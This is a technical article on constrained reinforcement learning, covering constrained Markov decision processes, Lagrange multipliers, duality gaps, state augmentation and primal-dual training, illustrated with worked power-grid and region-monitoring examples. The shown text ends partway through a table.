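# Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Lagrangian Safety Limits in Resource Allocation

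## Allocating under a limit: the constrained Markov decision process

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward while keeping one or more measured costs under set limits. Engineers use it to allocate scarce resources, such as electricity, bandwidth, money or staff time, when a single score would not capture everything they want. A mobile network operator, for example, wants traffic to flow and energy use to stay under a ceiling. The theory is much older than the current learning methods. Beutler and Ross wrote *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (1985) with computer and communication networks in mind, and Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* set out the model that surveys of the field still start from.

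### The parts of the model

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) introduces the subject with the example of a sensor on a wireless link. At each moment the sensor can send a packet or hold it in a queue. A packet that gets through earns a reward of one, and a held packet earns nothing. Sending uses power, and the chance of success depends on how much power the sensor uses and on the condition of the channel. The aim is to deliver as many packets as possible while keeping average power use under a limit.

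The *state* is the information on which the next choice depends, in this case the condition of the channel and the length of the queue. An *action* is one of the available choices. A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. It is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in every state, and randomised otherwise. An *episode* is one run from a starting state through a fixed number of steps, $H$. At every step the agent collects a *reward*, the number it learns to maximise, and incurs a *cost*, a separate number that the designer measures and wants to bound. The process is a *Markov* decision process if the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

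The problem in a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le d .$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $c$ the cost of taking action $a_h$ in state $s_h$. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all episodes the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability, and $d$ is the limit. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. When the cost is something spent, such as money or energy, the limit is usually called a budget.

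This constraint limits the expected cost, so a single episode may exceed $d$ if other episodes fall far enough below it. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that it remains a common way to formalise safety. One reason for its popularity is computational. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the expected cost has the same mathematical form as the expected reward, so the same tools can handle both.

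### A power grid with two plans

As an illustration, suppose a controller runs a city's electricity supply overnight and chooses one of two plans at dusk. The cautious plan earns a reward of 6 and causes no outages. The aggressive plan keeps less spare capacity, earns a reward of 10, and causes 10 outage-hours, where an outage-hour is one district without power for one hour. The limit is an average of 2 outage-hours per night. Each night is an episode with one state and one step.

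The only two deterministic policies are always choosing the cautious plan, which earns a reward of 6 and meets the limit, and always choosing the aggressive plan, which earns 10 but incurs five times the permitted cost. If the controller instead chooses the aggressive plan with probability $p$, the expected reward is $6(1-p)+10p = 6+4p$ and the expected cost is $10p$. The reward grows with $p$, so the best policy uses the largest $p$ that the limit permits. Since $10p\le 2$, this is $p=0.2$, which gives an expected reward of 6.8.

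The policy is optimal, and its expected cost is exactly the limit of 2 outage-hours per night. But in a typical year, about 292 nights have no outage-hours and about 73 have 10, which is five times the limit.

A fixed rota of four cautious nights followed by one aggressive night would produce the same averages without randomness. The controller would then have to track its position in the rota, which the state described here does not include.

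### Why the best policy may need a coin

In a finite Markov decision process without a cost limit, some deterministic policy is always among the best. A limit can change that. In the power grid example, one deterministic policy costs 2 less than the limit, the other costs 8 more, and no deterministic policy falls between them. Choosing randomly between the two, with the right probabilities, makes the expected cost equal the limit.

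Beutler and Ross proved that this pattern holds generally for long-run averages when the number of states is finite and some state is reachable from every other under any deterministic policy. They subtracted the cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, from the reward and showed that the average cost of the best policy never rises as the multiplier increases. If some multiplier brings that cost exactly to the limit, a deterministic policy is optimal. Otherwise, the cost jumps past the limit at some multiplier. The policies on the two sides of the jump are equally good at that multiplier, and a coin with the right bias brings the average cost exactly to the limit. The result covers the case of practical interest, in which every reward-maximizing policy exceeds the limit but some other policy stays strictly below it.

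Beutler and Ross's controller tosses a biased coin at every step, whereas a *mixture policy* draws one of several stored policies at random and follows it for the whole episode. The two are equivalent in the power grid example, where each night has only one step, but they differ over many steps. The expected cost of a mixture policy is the weighted average of its members' costs. Beutler and Ross warn that the long-run state frequencies under a step-by-step coin do not average this way, so the right bias has to be calculated separately.

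An optimal policy needs very little randomness. In a note added in proof, Beutler and Ross report that a single limit never requires randomizing in more than one state. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) extends the result to $K$ limits on long-run averages, where randomizing in $K$ states is enough. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a matching bound for discounted totals, in which later amounts count for less. With $M$ limits, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy would.

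A limit on an average also links otherwise unrelated situations. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay, which scores nothing, or move right, which earns +1 in reward and −1 on a second score. On the right, it can only stay, which earns +1 on both. The second score must average at least zero, and only the first step counts. If 80% of episodes start on the left, the best policy moves right from there a quarter of the time. Its expected reward is 0.4, twice that of the best permissible deterministic policy, which always stays. If only 60% of episodes start on the left, the best policy moves right from there two-thirds of the time.

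The best action on the left therefore depends on how often episodes start on the right, because those episodes leave room under the limit for the risky move. This does not happen in ordinary dynamic programming, which relies on Bellman's principle of optimality that the best continuation from a state is the same however the agent reached it. According to *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), limits on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates this principle, whereas limits on each realised path do not. As Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, this means one can no longer find the optimum by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state.

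A serious objection to randomized policies is that it is unclear who is accountable when chance decides what a website visitor sees or what a self-driving car does. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concedes the point, and notes that controlled pseudorandom numbers would make decisions reproducible but no easier to justify. The same objection would presumably apply if a random draw decided which district lost power.

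If randomized policies are ruled out, even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. The proof in the blog post converts a well-known hard problem, finding a tour that visits every point of a network exactly once, into a CMDP. The points become states, and a deterministic policy picks one outgoing link at each. The limits require the discounted reward to equal the value that a complete tour would earn.

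### Occupancy measures and the linear program

With randomisation allowed, the problem becomes much easier, thanks to a change of variables. Instead of looking for action probabilities directly, one looks for the *occupancy measure*, the probability $q_h(s,a)$ that at step $h$ the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Expected reward and expected cost are both plain weighted sums of these numbers. For a problem with known transition probabilities $P_h$ and starting probabilities $\mu$, and with reward in place of the cost that Efroni and colleagues minimise, the CMDP turns into

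$$\max_{q\ge 0}\;\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)$$

subject to three sets of conditions:

$$\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)\le d,$$

$$\sum_a q_1(s,a)=\mu(s)\quad\text{for every } s,$$

$$\sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } h\ge 2.$$

The top line is the cost limit. The other two require that episodes start as specified and that the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there from the previous step. Everything is linear in $q$, so standard linear programming software can solve the problem. The policy is then $\pi_h(a\mid s)=q_h(s,a)/\sum_b q_h(s,b)$ wherever the state has positive probability. Efroni and colleagues credit Altman with showing that linear programming can solve the constrained problem. Aggarwal and colleagues give the version for long-run averages, in which the step index drops out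 and the flow into each state must equal the flow out.

For the power grid there are two unknowns, the shares of cautious and aggressive nights:

$$\max\; 6q_C+10q_A\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_C+q_A=1,\;\; 10q_A\le 2,\;\; q_C,q_A\ge 0 .$$

Geometry explains why the optimal policy uses a coin flip. The possible occupancy measures form a solid shape with flat faces, and if a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner. Without the cost limit, every corner belongs to a deterministic policy. The limit cuts through the shape and creates new corners where it crosses the edges. Each new corner is a mixture of the two deterministic policies at the ends of its edge. In the power grid example, the shape is a line from "always cautious" to "always aggressive", and the optimum is where the limit cuts it, a fifth of the way along.

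The method requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have at the outset. It also has one unknown for every combination of step, state and action, so a problem with 100 steps, 10,000 states and 10 actions has ten million unknowns. Efroni and colleagues expect the computation to become prohibitive for large state spaces, and cite this as the motive for methods that adjust a weight on the cost during training.

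### Other ways to write the limit

The expected-cost constraint is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le d$, where $C=\sum_h c(s_h,a_h)$ is the total cost of one episode. It is one of several options. Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven formulations, and *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Halev and Liu, sorts constraints into cumulative ones, which apply to a running total or mean, and instantaneous ones, which apply to each step. Four alternatives to the expected-cost constraint matter most for the problems in this field.

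A **probability constraint** bounds how often an episode goes over the limit:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C>d)\le\delta .$$

Liu and colleagues give the example of people who share a mobile-phone plan. Each person is assigned a portion, and they may exceed their portions only a limited number of times.

A **tail-average constraint** bounds the mean cost of the worst episodes. The usual name for the quantity is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For the worst fraction $\tau$ of episodes the condition is

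$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(C)=\min_{z}\Big\{z+\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(C-z,0)\big]\Big\}\le d .$$

A **per-episode constraint** applies to every episode, apart from events of probability zero:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C\le d)=1 .$$

A **per-step constraint** applies at every step, with its own threshold $\xi$:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(c(s_h,a_h)\le\xi\big)=1\quad\text{for every } h .$$

The table applies each of them to the power grid. The 5% and the worst 10% are choices made for the example.

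| Limit | Condition on $p$ | Aggressive nights | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 2 outage-hours | $10p\le 2$ | 20% | 6.80 |
| More than 2 outage-hours on at most 5% of nights | $p\le 0.05$ | 5% | 6.20 |
| Worst 10% of nights average at most 2 | $10p/0.1\le 2$ | 2% | 6.08 |
| At most 2 on every night | $p=0$ | none | 6.00 |
| At most 2 at every step, one step per night | $p=0$ | none | 6.00 |

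All five rows use the number 2, and in everyday language any of them could be called "a limit of two outage-hours", but the permissible share of aggressive nights ranges from one in five to none.

The tail-average constraint lies between the expected-cost and per-episode constraints. If the tail is the whole distribution ($\tau=1$), it is the same as the expected-cost constraint. As the tail shrinks towards zero, so does the permissible share of aggressive nights. The per-episode constraint is stricter still, and *Saute RL* (2022), which presents a method for it, describes it as much stronger than limits on the average or the CVaR. It reduces the controller's reward by 0.8 per night compared with the expected-cost optimum. Whether that is a large sacrifice depends on how a ten-hour night affects people, and neither the reward nor the limit includes that information.

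A probability constraint, in turn, ignores severity. Suppose an aggressive night caused 50 outage-hours instead of 10. The expected-cost constraint would then permit aggressive nights only 4% of the time. The 5% probability constraint would not change, so the average could rise to 2.5 outage-hours. Neither constraint implies the other, which is why Mestres and colleagues treat them as separate problems.

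A designer can still use an expected-cost limit to bound the probability of entering an unsafe state by choosing the cost carefully. In the standard method, described by Wachi and colleagues, each step in an unsafe state adds one unit of cost. The probability of ever entering such a state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so an expected-cost limit of 0.05 guarantees a probability of at most 5%. The guarantee is conservative. A policy that enters an unsafe state in only 1% of episodes, but stays there for ten steps each time, has an expected cost of 0.1 and exceeds the limit. Designers accept this because optimising directly under probability constraints on the cumulative cost is NP-hard, as Liu and colleagues note.

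Per-step constraints can be the loosest of all, even though they look like the strictest. The last row of the table treats the night as one step. Suppose instead that each step is an hour and the aggressive plan leaves one district dark in each of ten hours. No hour has more than one outage-hour, so the plan always satisfies a per-step limit of 2. The controller therefore runs it every night, for a reward of 10. One way to fix this is to set the threshold at each hour to whatever remains of the night's allowance of 2. The per-step constraint then enforces the per-episode limit, provided that the policy can observe the remaining allowance. Adding this quantity to the state is a form of *state augmentation*.

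One clear advantage of per-step limits is that some can be checked before the agent acts. Liu and colleagues distinguish explicit constraints, such as storage capacity, which a formula can check for each action, from implicit ones, such as network latency, which depend on the outcome and which the system must model or learn. A designer can enforce an explicit constraint with a shield, a component that blocks or replaces a forbidden action before the agent carries it out.

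### Three questions about any limit

Slack is the gap between the cost incurred and the limit. Each cautious night leaves 2 outage-hours of slack. Four such nights leave 8, and an aggressive night uses those 8 together with its own 2. When the limit applies to an average, optimisation builds up slack where lowering the cost sacrifices little reward and uses it where the reward is highest. In the cases Beutler and Ross's proof covers, the coin's bias brings the optimal policy's average cost exactly up to the limit, leaving no slack on average. A regulator who set 2 as an outer bound, expecting an average nearer to 0.5, would therefore get 2. People often say that such a policy "exploits" the limit, which here means only that the optimisation uses whatever the constraint permits, without implying intent.

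Unmeasured costs are harms that no cost function in the problem records. An outage-hour counts the same in a warehouse district at 3 a.m. as on a street with a hospital. All 10 outage-hours of an aggressive night could fall on the same district every time, and the cost would still be 10. The grid might also avoid outages by letting the voltage sag, which damages equipment but does not count as an outage. Tightening the limit from 2 to 1 does not address these harms and can make them worse, since shifting harm out of the measured category is one way to comply.

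In the power grid problem, the cost is averaged over nights and also over districts, because it adds the districts together. In other problems it is averaged over time, often with discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a unit of cost 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37, so late harms take up little of the limit.

During training there is a further average, over the successive policies that the agent tries. Write $V_k$ for the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$. Efroni and colleagues compare two ways of adding up the violations over $K$ episodes:

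$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(V_k-d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\,V_k-d).$$

Suppose that during training the controller alternates between the fully cautious policy and a policy that is aggressive 40% of the time, with an expected cost of 4. After 100 episodes, the left-hand sum is zero and the right-hand sum is 100. The left-hand sum allows *error cancellation*, in which low cost in one episode compensates for a violation in another. Efroni and colleagues could bound the right-hand sum for their algorithms based on the linear program. They could bound only the left-hand sum for their algorithms that adjust a Lagrange multiplier on the cost, which need less computation and are closer to what practitioners use.

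## Dividing time among places: why a fixed price cannot always produce the right policy

Algorithms that adjust a Lagrange multiplier, λ, replace a limit with a price. They subtract λ from the reward for every unit of cost and look for the value of λ at which the best policy keeps to the limit. For a large class of problems, there is provably a price at which the maximum of the Lagrangian equals the highest reward obtainable under the limit. An agent trained at that price can still learn a policy that breaks the limit.

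### The Lagrangian and the dual function

Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy and $V_c(\pi)$ for its expected cost. The *Lagrangian* combines them into one score:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

Cost above the limit $d$ lowers the score, and slack raises it. For a fixed λ the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so finding the policy with the best score is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r-\lambda c$. The *dual function* is the best score at each price:

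$$D(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

For every price $\lambda$, $D(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the best reward achievable under the limit. A policy that meets the limit has $V_c(\pi)\le d$, so its score is at least its reward, and $D(\lambda)$ is the maximum score over all policies. The *dual problem* is to find the price with the lowest bound.

In the power grid example, choosing the aggressive plan with probability $p$ gives

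$$L(p,\lambda)=6+4p-\lambda(10p-2)=6+2\lambda+(4-10\lambda)\,p .$$

If λ is below 0.4, the score rises with $p$, so the best choice is to be aggressive all the time, and $D(\lambda)=10-8\lambda$. If λ is above 0.4, the best choice is to be cautious all the time, and $D(\lambda)=6+2\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda^*=0.4$, where the dual value is 6.8, equal to the reward of the 20% mix. $\lambda^*$ is also the reward gained per extra outage-hour allowed. For example, raising the limit from 2 outage-hours to 3 would permit $p=0.3$ and increase the reward by 0.4 to 7.2.

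At this price the cautious plan scores $6+0.4\times 2=6.8$ and the aggressive plan scores $10-0.4\times 8=6.8$, so every mixture of the two also scores 6.8. A learning algorithm that maximises $r-0.4c$ could return the 20% mix, but it could also return the always-aggressive policy, which breaks the limit. At a slightly lower price the always-aggressive policy is the only best one, and at a slightly higher price the always-cautious policy is, so no price makes the 20% mix the unique best policy.

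What separates the mix from the other tied policies is *complementary slackness*. When the dual value equals the best reward, an optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\lambda^*\big(d-V_c(\pi^*)\big)=0 .$$

The policy's score is its reward plus $\lambda^*$ times its slack. This score cannot exceed $D(\lambda^*)$, which already equals the reward, so $\lambda^*$ times the slack must be zero. If the price is positive, the policy therefore uses the whole limit. If the city raised its limit to 12 outage-hours, the always-aggressive policy would leave 2 unused, and the optimal price would be zero. With the limit at 2, complementary slackness gives $10p=2$ and hence $p=0.2$, but this calculation uses the limit itself because the price alone does not determine $p$.

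### When the bound is exact

The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest upper bound and the best constrained reward. It is normally zero for convex problems. A CMDP is not convex in the policy, because averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not generally average their rewards and costs. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is still zero for discounted totals.

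Their proof is based on how the best obtainable reward changes with the limit. Averaging the occupancy measures of optimal policies for two different limits gives another valid occupancy measure, so some policy produces it. That policy's reward and cost are halfway between those of the two original policies. The best reward at the halfway limit is therefore at least the average of the best rewards at the two original limits, so the curve of best reward against limit is concave. In the power grid example, the curve is $6+0.4d$ up to $d=10$ and flat at 10 afterwards. Under mild conditions, a concave curve implies a zero gap.

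The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy stays strictly inside every limit (*Slater's condition*). It also relies on allowing any randomised policy. If the city permits only deterministic policies, the best one that meets the limit earns 6. The dual function does not change, because at every price either always-cautious or always-aggressive already attains the maximum that defines it. The dual value therefore stays at 6.8, leaving a gap of 0.8.

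Neural networks cannot represent every randomised policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within an error ε in every state, the loss from solving the dual problem is at most a constant times $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the error by 100. In their test, an agent crossed a grid by one of two bridges and had to avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The loss nearly vanished when the algorithm found the exact best policy at each price, and it grew when the researchers made the policy coarser by grouping states together. They also caution that commonly used networks often output only the mean of a distribution, sometimes with its variance, and so do not meet the theorem's assumption.

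Uncertainty about the environment can bring the gap back. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the transition probabilities may lie anywhere in a range and the gap is positive. The gap shrinks to zero when the range narrows to a single known value.

### A third of the time in each of two places

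A zero gap concerns the value of the best policy, and we may learn little from it about the policy itself. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small monitoring problem. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to region 1 or region 2, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base.

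In the terms used so far, the reward is 1 for each step at the base. There are two costs, one for each region, and each is 1 whenever the agent is somewhere else, with a limit of 2/3 on its long-run average. Pricing absence from a region is the same as paying for presence, so the weighted reward per step is

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{base}]+\lambda_1\big(\mathbb{1}[\text{region 1}]-\tfrac13\big)+\lambda_2\big(\mathbb{1}[\text{region 2}]-\tfrac13\big),$$

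where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the agent is in that place and 0 otherwise.

The solution is easy to find by hand. In every place, the agent chooses between its two available moves with equal probability, so in the long run it spends a third of its time in each place. No policy can do better, because the two requirements take up two-thirds of the time and leave at most a third for the base.

No choice of weights leads an agent to this policy:

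| Weights | What earns the most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_2<\lambda_1<1$ | Alternating between the base and region 1 | Region 2 gets no time |
| $\lambda_1=\lambda_2<1$ | Half the time at the base, any split of the rest | At least one region gets a quarter or less |
| $\lambda_1>1$ and $\lambda_1>\lambda_2$ | Staying in region 1 for good | Region 2 and the base get no time |
| $\lambda_1=\lambda_2>1$ | Never being at the base, any split between regions | The base gets no time |
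| $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$ | Every policy | The weights rule nothing out |

Swapping the regions gives the remaining unequal cases, apart from ties where the larger weight is exactly 1, and those leave one region unvisited.

No choice of weights makes the required division, a third of the time in each place, better than all the others. The possible divisions, plotted as points, fill a trapezoid with four corners: all the time in region 1, all the time in region 2, and an even split between the base and either region. A weighted sum of the three shares reaches its maximum only at a corner or along an edge, unless the weights are all equal, in which case the sum is the same everywhere. The required division lies inside the trapezoid, so it maximizes the sum only when every other division does too.

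The optimal weights are therefore $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$. The dual value there is $1-\tfrac23=\tfrac13$, which equals the best possible share of time at the base, so the duality gap is zero and the weights are correct. The same weights are correct for many other requirements. For example, a designer who wants 60% of the time in region 1 and 10% in region 2 gets them too, because that division also lies inside the trapezoid. Two designers with very different limits would therefore train their agents on the same reward, apart from a constant.

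Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state as a proposition that the optimal constrained policies always maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal price, but other policies may maximise it too. Such ties are probably common. With the price fixed, the problem is unconstrained and always has a deterministic policy among its best, so whenever the limits require randomness, policies must tie at the optimal price. The same four researchers had written in 2019 that a zero gap makes the constrained and weighted problems essentially equivalent. Their 2021 paper makes a much narrower claim, that the two problems have the same optimal value but can have different sets of optimal policies.

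The monitoring problem also falls outside the older duality proofs. The 2019 theorem covers discounted totals, while the requirements here concern long-run averages. For averages, the standard proof assumes that every policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. A policy that never leaves a region once it has arrived violates this assumption, because it could settle in either one. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) proved a zero duality gap under a weaker condition, which holds whenever the agent can travel from any state to any other. The proof had to handle occupancy measures that no fixed rule can produce. For example, an agent that starts in region 1 and follows a fixed rule cannot spend half its time in each region and none at the base, because it must pass through the base to change regions, but it can get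 arbitrarily close to that split. These missing measures all lie on the boundary of the set of occupancy measures and none is a corner, which is enough for the proof. It remains unclear whether the gap is zero when some states are permanently cut off from others.

### Making the multiplier an input

Instead of using a fair coin, the agent could also divide its time equally by repeating a six-step cycle: base, region 1, region 1, base, region 2, region 2. To follow this cycle, the agent has to remember where it came from, because it cannot work that out from its position alone. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues supply this memory by adding the multipliers to the state. Their method, a form of state augmentation, has a training phase and an execution phase.

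During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of state $s$ and multipliers $\lambda$. Any standard reinforcement learning method can then train the policy $\pi(s,\lambda)$ on the reward weighted by the sampled multipliers. Training does this without searching for the right multipliers, and it produces a single policy that takes the current multipliers as an input and gives the best response to them.

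Execution then repeats the following steps for as long as the agent operates:

1. Start with all multipliers at zero.
2. Hold the multipliers fixed and follow $\pi(s,\lambda)$ for an epoch of $T_0$ steps.
3. Measure the average of each cost over the epoch.
4. Replace each multiplier with $\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\text{average cost}-d)\big)$, where η is the step size, and return to step 2.

On the power grid, let each epoch be one night and set η = 0.06. An aggressive night raises the multiplier by $0.06\times 8=0.48$, and a cautious night lowers it by $0.06\times 2=0.12$. The first night is aggressive because the multiplier starts at zero. The multiplier rises to 0.48, which is above 0.4, so the second night is cautious and lowers it to 0.36. The third night is aggressive and raises it to 0.84. Four cautious nights then return it to 0.36, and the cycle repeats. The controller now follows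 the rota of four cautious nights and one aggressive night, using the multiplier's value to track its position in the rota.

In the monitoring problem, each multiplier measures how far the agent has fallen short of the required time in a region. As long as the multiplier never hits zero, it equals $\eta/T_0$ times the number of missing steps. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used η = 0.5 and epochs of 10 steps, so a multiplier of 1 meant 20 missing steps. While both multipliers are below 1, the agent alternates between the base and the region with the larger multiplier. Over such an epoch, that region's multiplier falls by 1/12 and the other rises by 1/6, so their sum rises by 1/12. Once a multiplier passes 1, the agent stays in that region for the whole epoch. Its multiplier then falls by 1/3 while the other rises by 1/6, so the sum falls by 1/6. Ignoring the few steps spent changing regions,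 these changes cancel when there are two alternating epochs for every epoch spent in one region. The base then gets half of two-thirds of the time, which is the required third.

As expected, the probability of staying in region 1 during the run jumped between 0 and 1 as the region's multiplier crossed 1. Region 1 did not get exactly a third of the time in any single epoch, but it averaged a third over all 1,000 epochs. The policy switched at once because it already contained a response to every multiplier value. An ordinary primal-dual method, which has to relearn its policy after each change in the multiplier, switched about 8,000 rollouts late in the same problem and fell further short in the meantime.

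An alternative is a mixture policy, which stores the successive policies and picks one at random. With neural networks, this requires keeping every set of parameters, which quickly becomes impractical, and averaging the parameters does not average the policies.

### What the guarantee covers

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if an agent follows the execution steps indefinitely, the long-run average along its actual trajectory meets every requirement with probability one. Its expected long-run reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds how far any cost can be from its limit in a single step. The theorem assumes Slater's condition, a policy that is the best response to every multiplier, and that an epoch's average is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average. The last assumption requires long epochs in practice, and a variant in the paper's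 appendix relaxes it.

The claim about trajectories is stronger than the original constraint. Suppose the agent starts at the base, tosses a coin once to choose a region, goes there and never leaves. Each region gets half of the time *in expectation*, so the policy meets both requirements, yet in every run one region is never watched. Theorem 1 rules this out because each run has to meet the requirements by itself.

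However, the theorem does not guarantee that any single policy the agent uses along the way is close to optimal. If an engineer stopped the updates and deployed the last policy, the agent could stay in region 1 permanently. The multipliers have to keep changing, so the system has to keep measuring the costs throughout deployment. A faulty sensor that wrongly recorded the agent in region 2 would lower that region's multiplier and keep the agent away from it.

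The theorem also does not cover any finite window. A smaller step size brings the reward closer to the optimum but makes the multiplier respond more slowly. With epochs of 10 steps and η = 0.01, a multiplier reaches 1 only after the agent has fallen 1,000 steps short of the requirement. This shortfall disappears from an infinite average, but it could matter a great deal to someone who relies on the agent to spot a fire this afternoon. The requirement sets shares of time but does not limit the interval between visits. Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues make the same point in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems*, using a simple controlled system. The best controller for that system satisfies a constraint on the sum over time but violates the corresponding per-step constraint at the second step.

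A larger test by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues had four regions in a square, with required shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. This is decent evidence that the method works with a learned policy in a continuous space, but the test was fairly easy because the requirements add up to only half of the agent's time and there was no other reward to maximise. Without another reward, the runs don't measure how much reward the method gives up.

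The method can also meet a limit in a useless way if the multipliers are wrong. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) extends the method to many electricity users who share a grid's capacity. Each agent's policy takes a multiplier as an input, and neighbouring agents exchange their multipliers until they roughly agree. With this exchange, the agents met both the capacity limit and the demand, at a cost within 0.2% of a centralised controller's. When the researchers switched it off, the same trained policies met the capacity limit only by postponing demand indefinitely.

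### Storing the violation instead of the price

Theorem 1 describes an agent that has finished training and runs forever. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, give guarantees for an agent that is still learning how its environment works, over a fixed number of steps $T$. They add a different quantity to the state: the cumulative violation $z$, which rises when a step's cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is below. The reward for each step becomes

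$$r(s,a)+\Phi(z)-\Phi(z'),$$

where $z'$ is the violation after the step. The function Φ is zero when $z$ is negative, curves upwards as violation builds up, and becomes a straight line beyond $z=\sqrt{T}$. Its slope acts as the price of further violation. The price is zero while the agent is in credit, grows in proportion to the accumulated violation, and stops at a cap. Over the whole run, the Φ terms cancel except for the last, so the agent's total is its ordinary reward minus a single charge for the violation that remains at the end.

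In the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, training treats the multiplier as fixed, so the policy does not anticipate how its actions will change the price. The method of Yu and colleagues keeps the reward function the same throughout and accounts for the movement of $z$ when planning. According to Yu and colleagues, this avoids the errors that a changing multiplier introduces into estimates of future reward. They prove that, with high probability, both the cumulative violation and the *regret*, the total reward lost relative to the best fixed policy, grow at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier methods that were practical to compute under comparably weak conditions had bounds proportional to $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the new bound limits the average violation over a million steps to about 0.001 per step, compared with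 0.01 for the earlier methods.

The violation in this result is a signed sum, so positive and negative errors can cancel. The variable $z$ can also fall far below zero during a long safe period, which lets an agent violate the constraint later without penalty. The multiplier in the earlier method cannot fall below zero, so most of the effect of a long safe period does not carry over.

The algorithm is also far from ready for large problems. It requires a finite list of states and actions, known reward and cost functions, and advance knowledge of how far inside the limit some policy can stay. Its running time grows with $T^{5/2}$ times the number of actions and the square of the number of states. For a million steps, $T^{5/2}$ alone is $10^{15}$. In simulations of 32,000 steps on a small chain of states, it had lower regret and lower violation than the primal-dual algorithm of Yu, Baek and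 Lee. Another baseline earned more reward than the best permissible policy, but only because its violation kept growing in proportion to time. It is an open question, even for linear models, whether the $\sqrt{T}$ rate is achievable with a practical amount of computation when the agent has to generalise across states.

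## A two-choice problem in which training never settles

State augmentation keeps updating the multiplier for as long as the agent operates. It is more common to train with a *primal-dual method*, which alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier, and then deploy the *last iterate*, the policy held at the end of training. On the power grid, a simple version of this procedure always ends with one of the two extreme policies, and which one the city gets depends on when training stops.

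### The algorithm, run by hand

Write $\pi_k$ for the policy and $\lambda_k$ for the price in iteration $k$. Starting from $\lambda_1=0$, each iteration has three steps:

1. Improve the policy on the priced reward $r-\lambda_k c$, and call the result $\pi_k$.
2. Calculate or estimate its expected cost $V_c(\pi_k)$.
3. Set $\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(V_c(\pi_k)-d)\big)$, where η is the step size.

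Methods differ in how far they optimize the policy in step 1. *Dual descent* finds the best policy for the current price, or one very close to it. Primal-dual methods in the narrower sense make one small change to the policy before going to step 2. The calculation below uses dual descent, because finding the best policy is easy with only two plans to compare.

In this example, the step size η is 0.05 and ties go to the cautious plan. As shown earlier, the aggressive plan is best whenever the multiplier is below 0.4. It exceeds the limit of 2 outage-hours by 8, so each update under it raises the multiplier by 0.4. The cautious plan stays 2 outage-hours below the limit, so each update under it lowers the multiplier by 0.1.

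| Iteration | Price | Best policy | Expected cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always aggressive | 10 | 0.4 |
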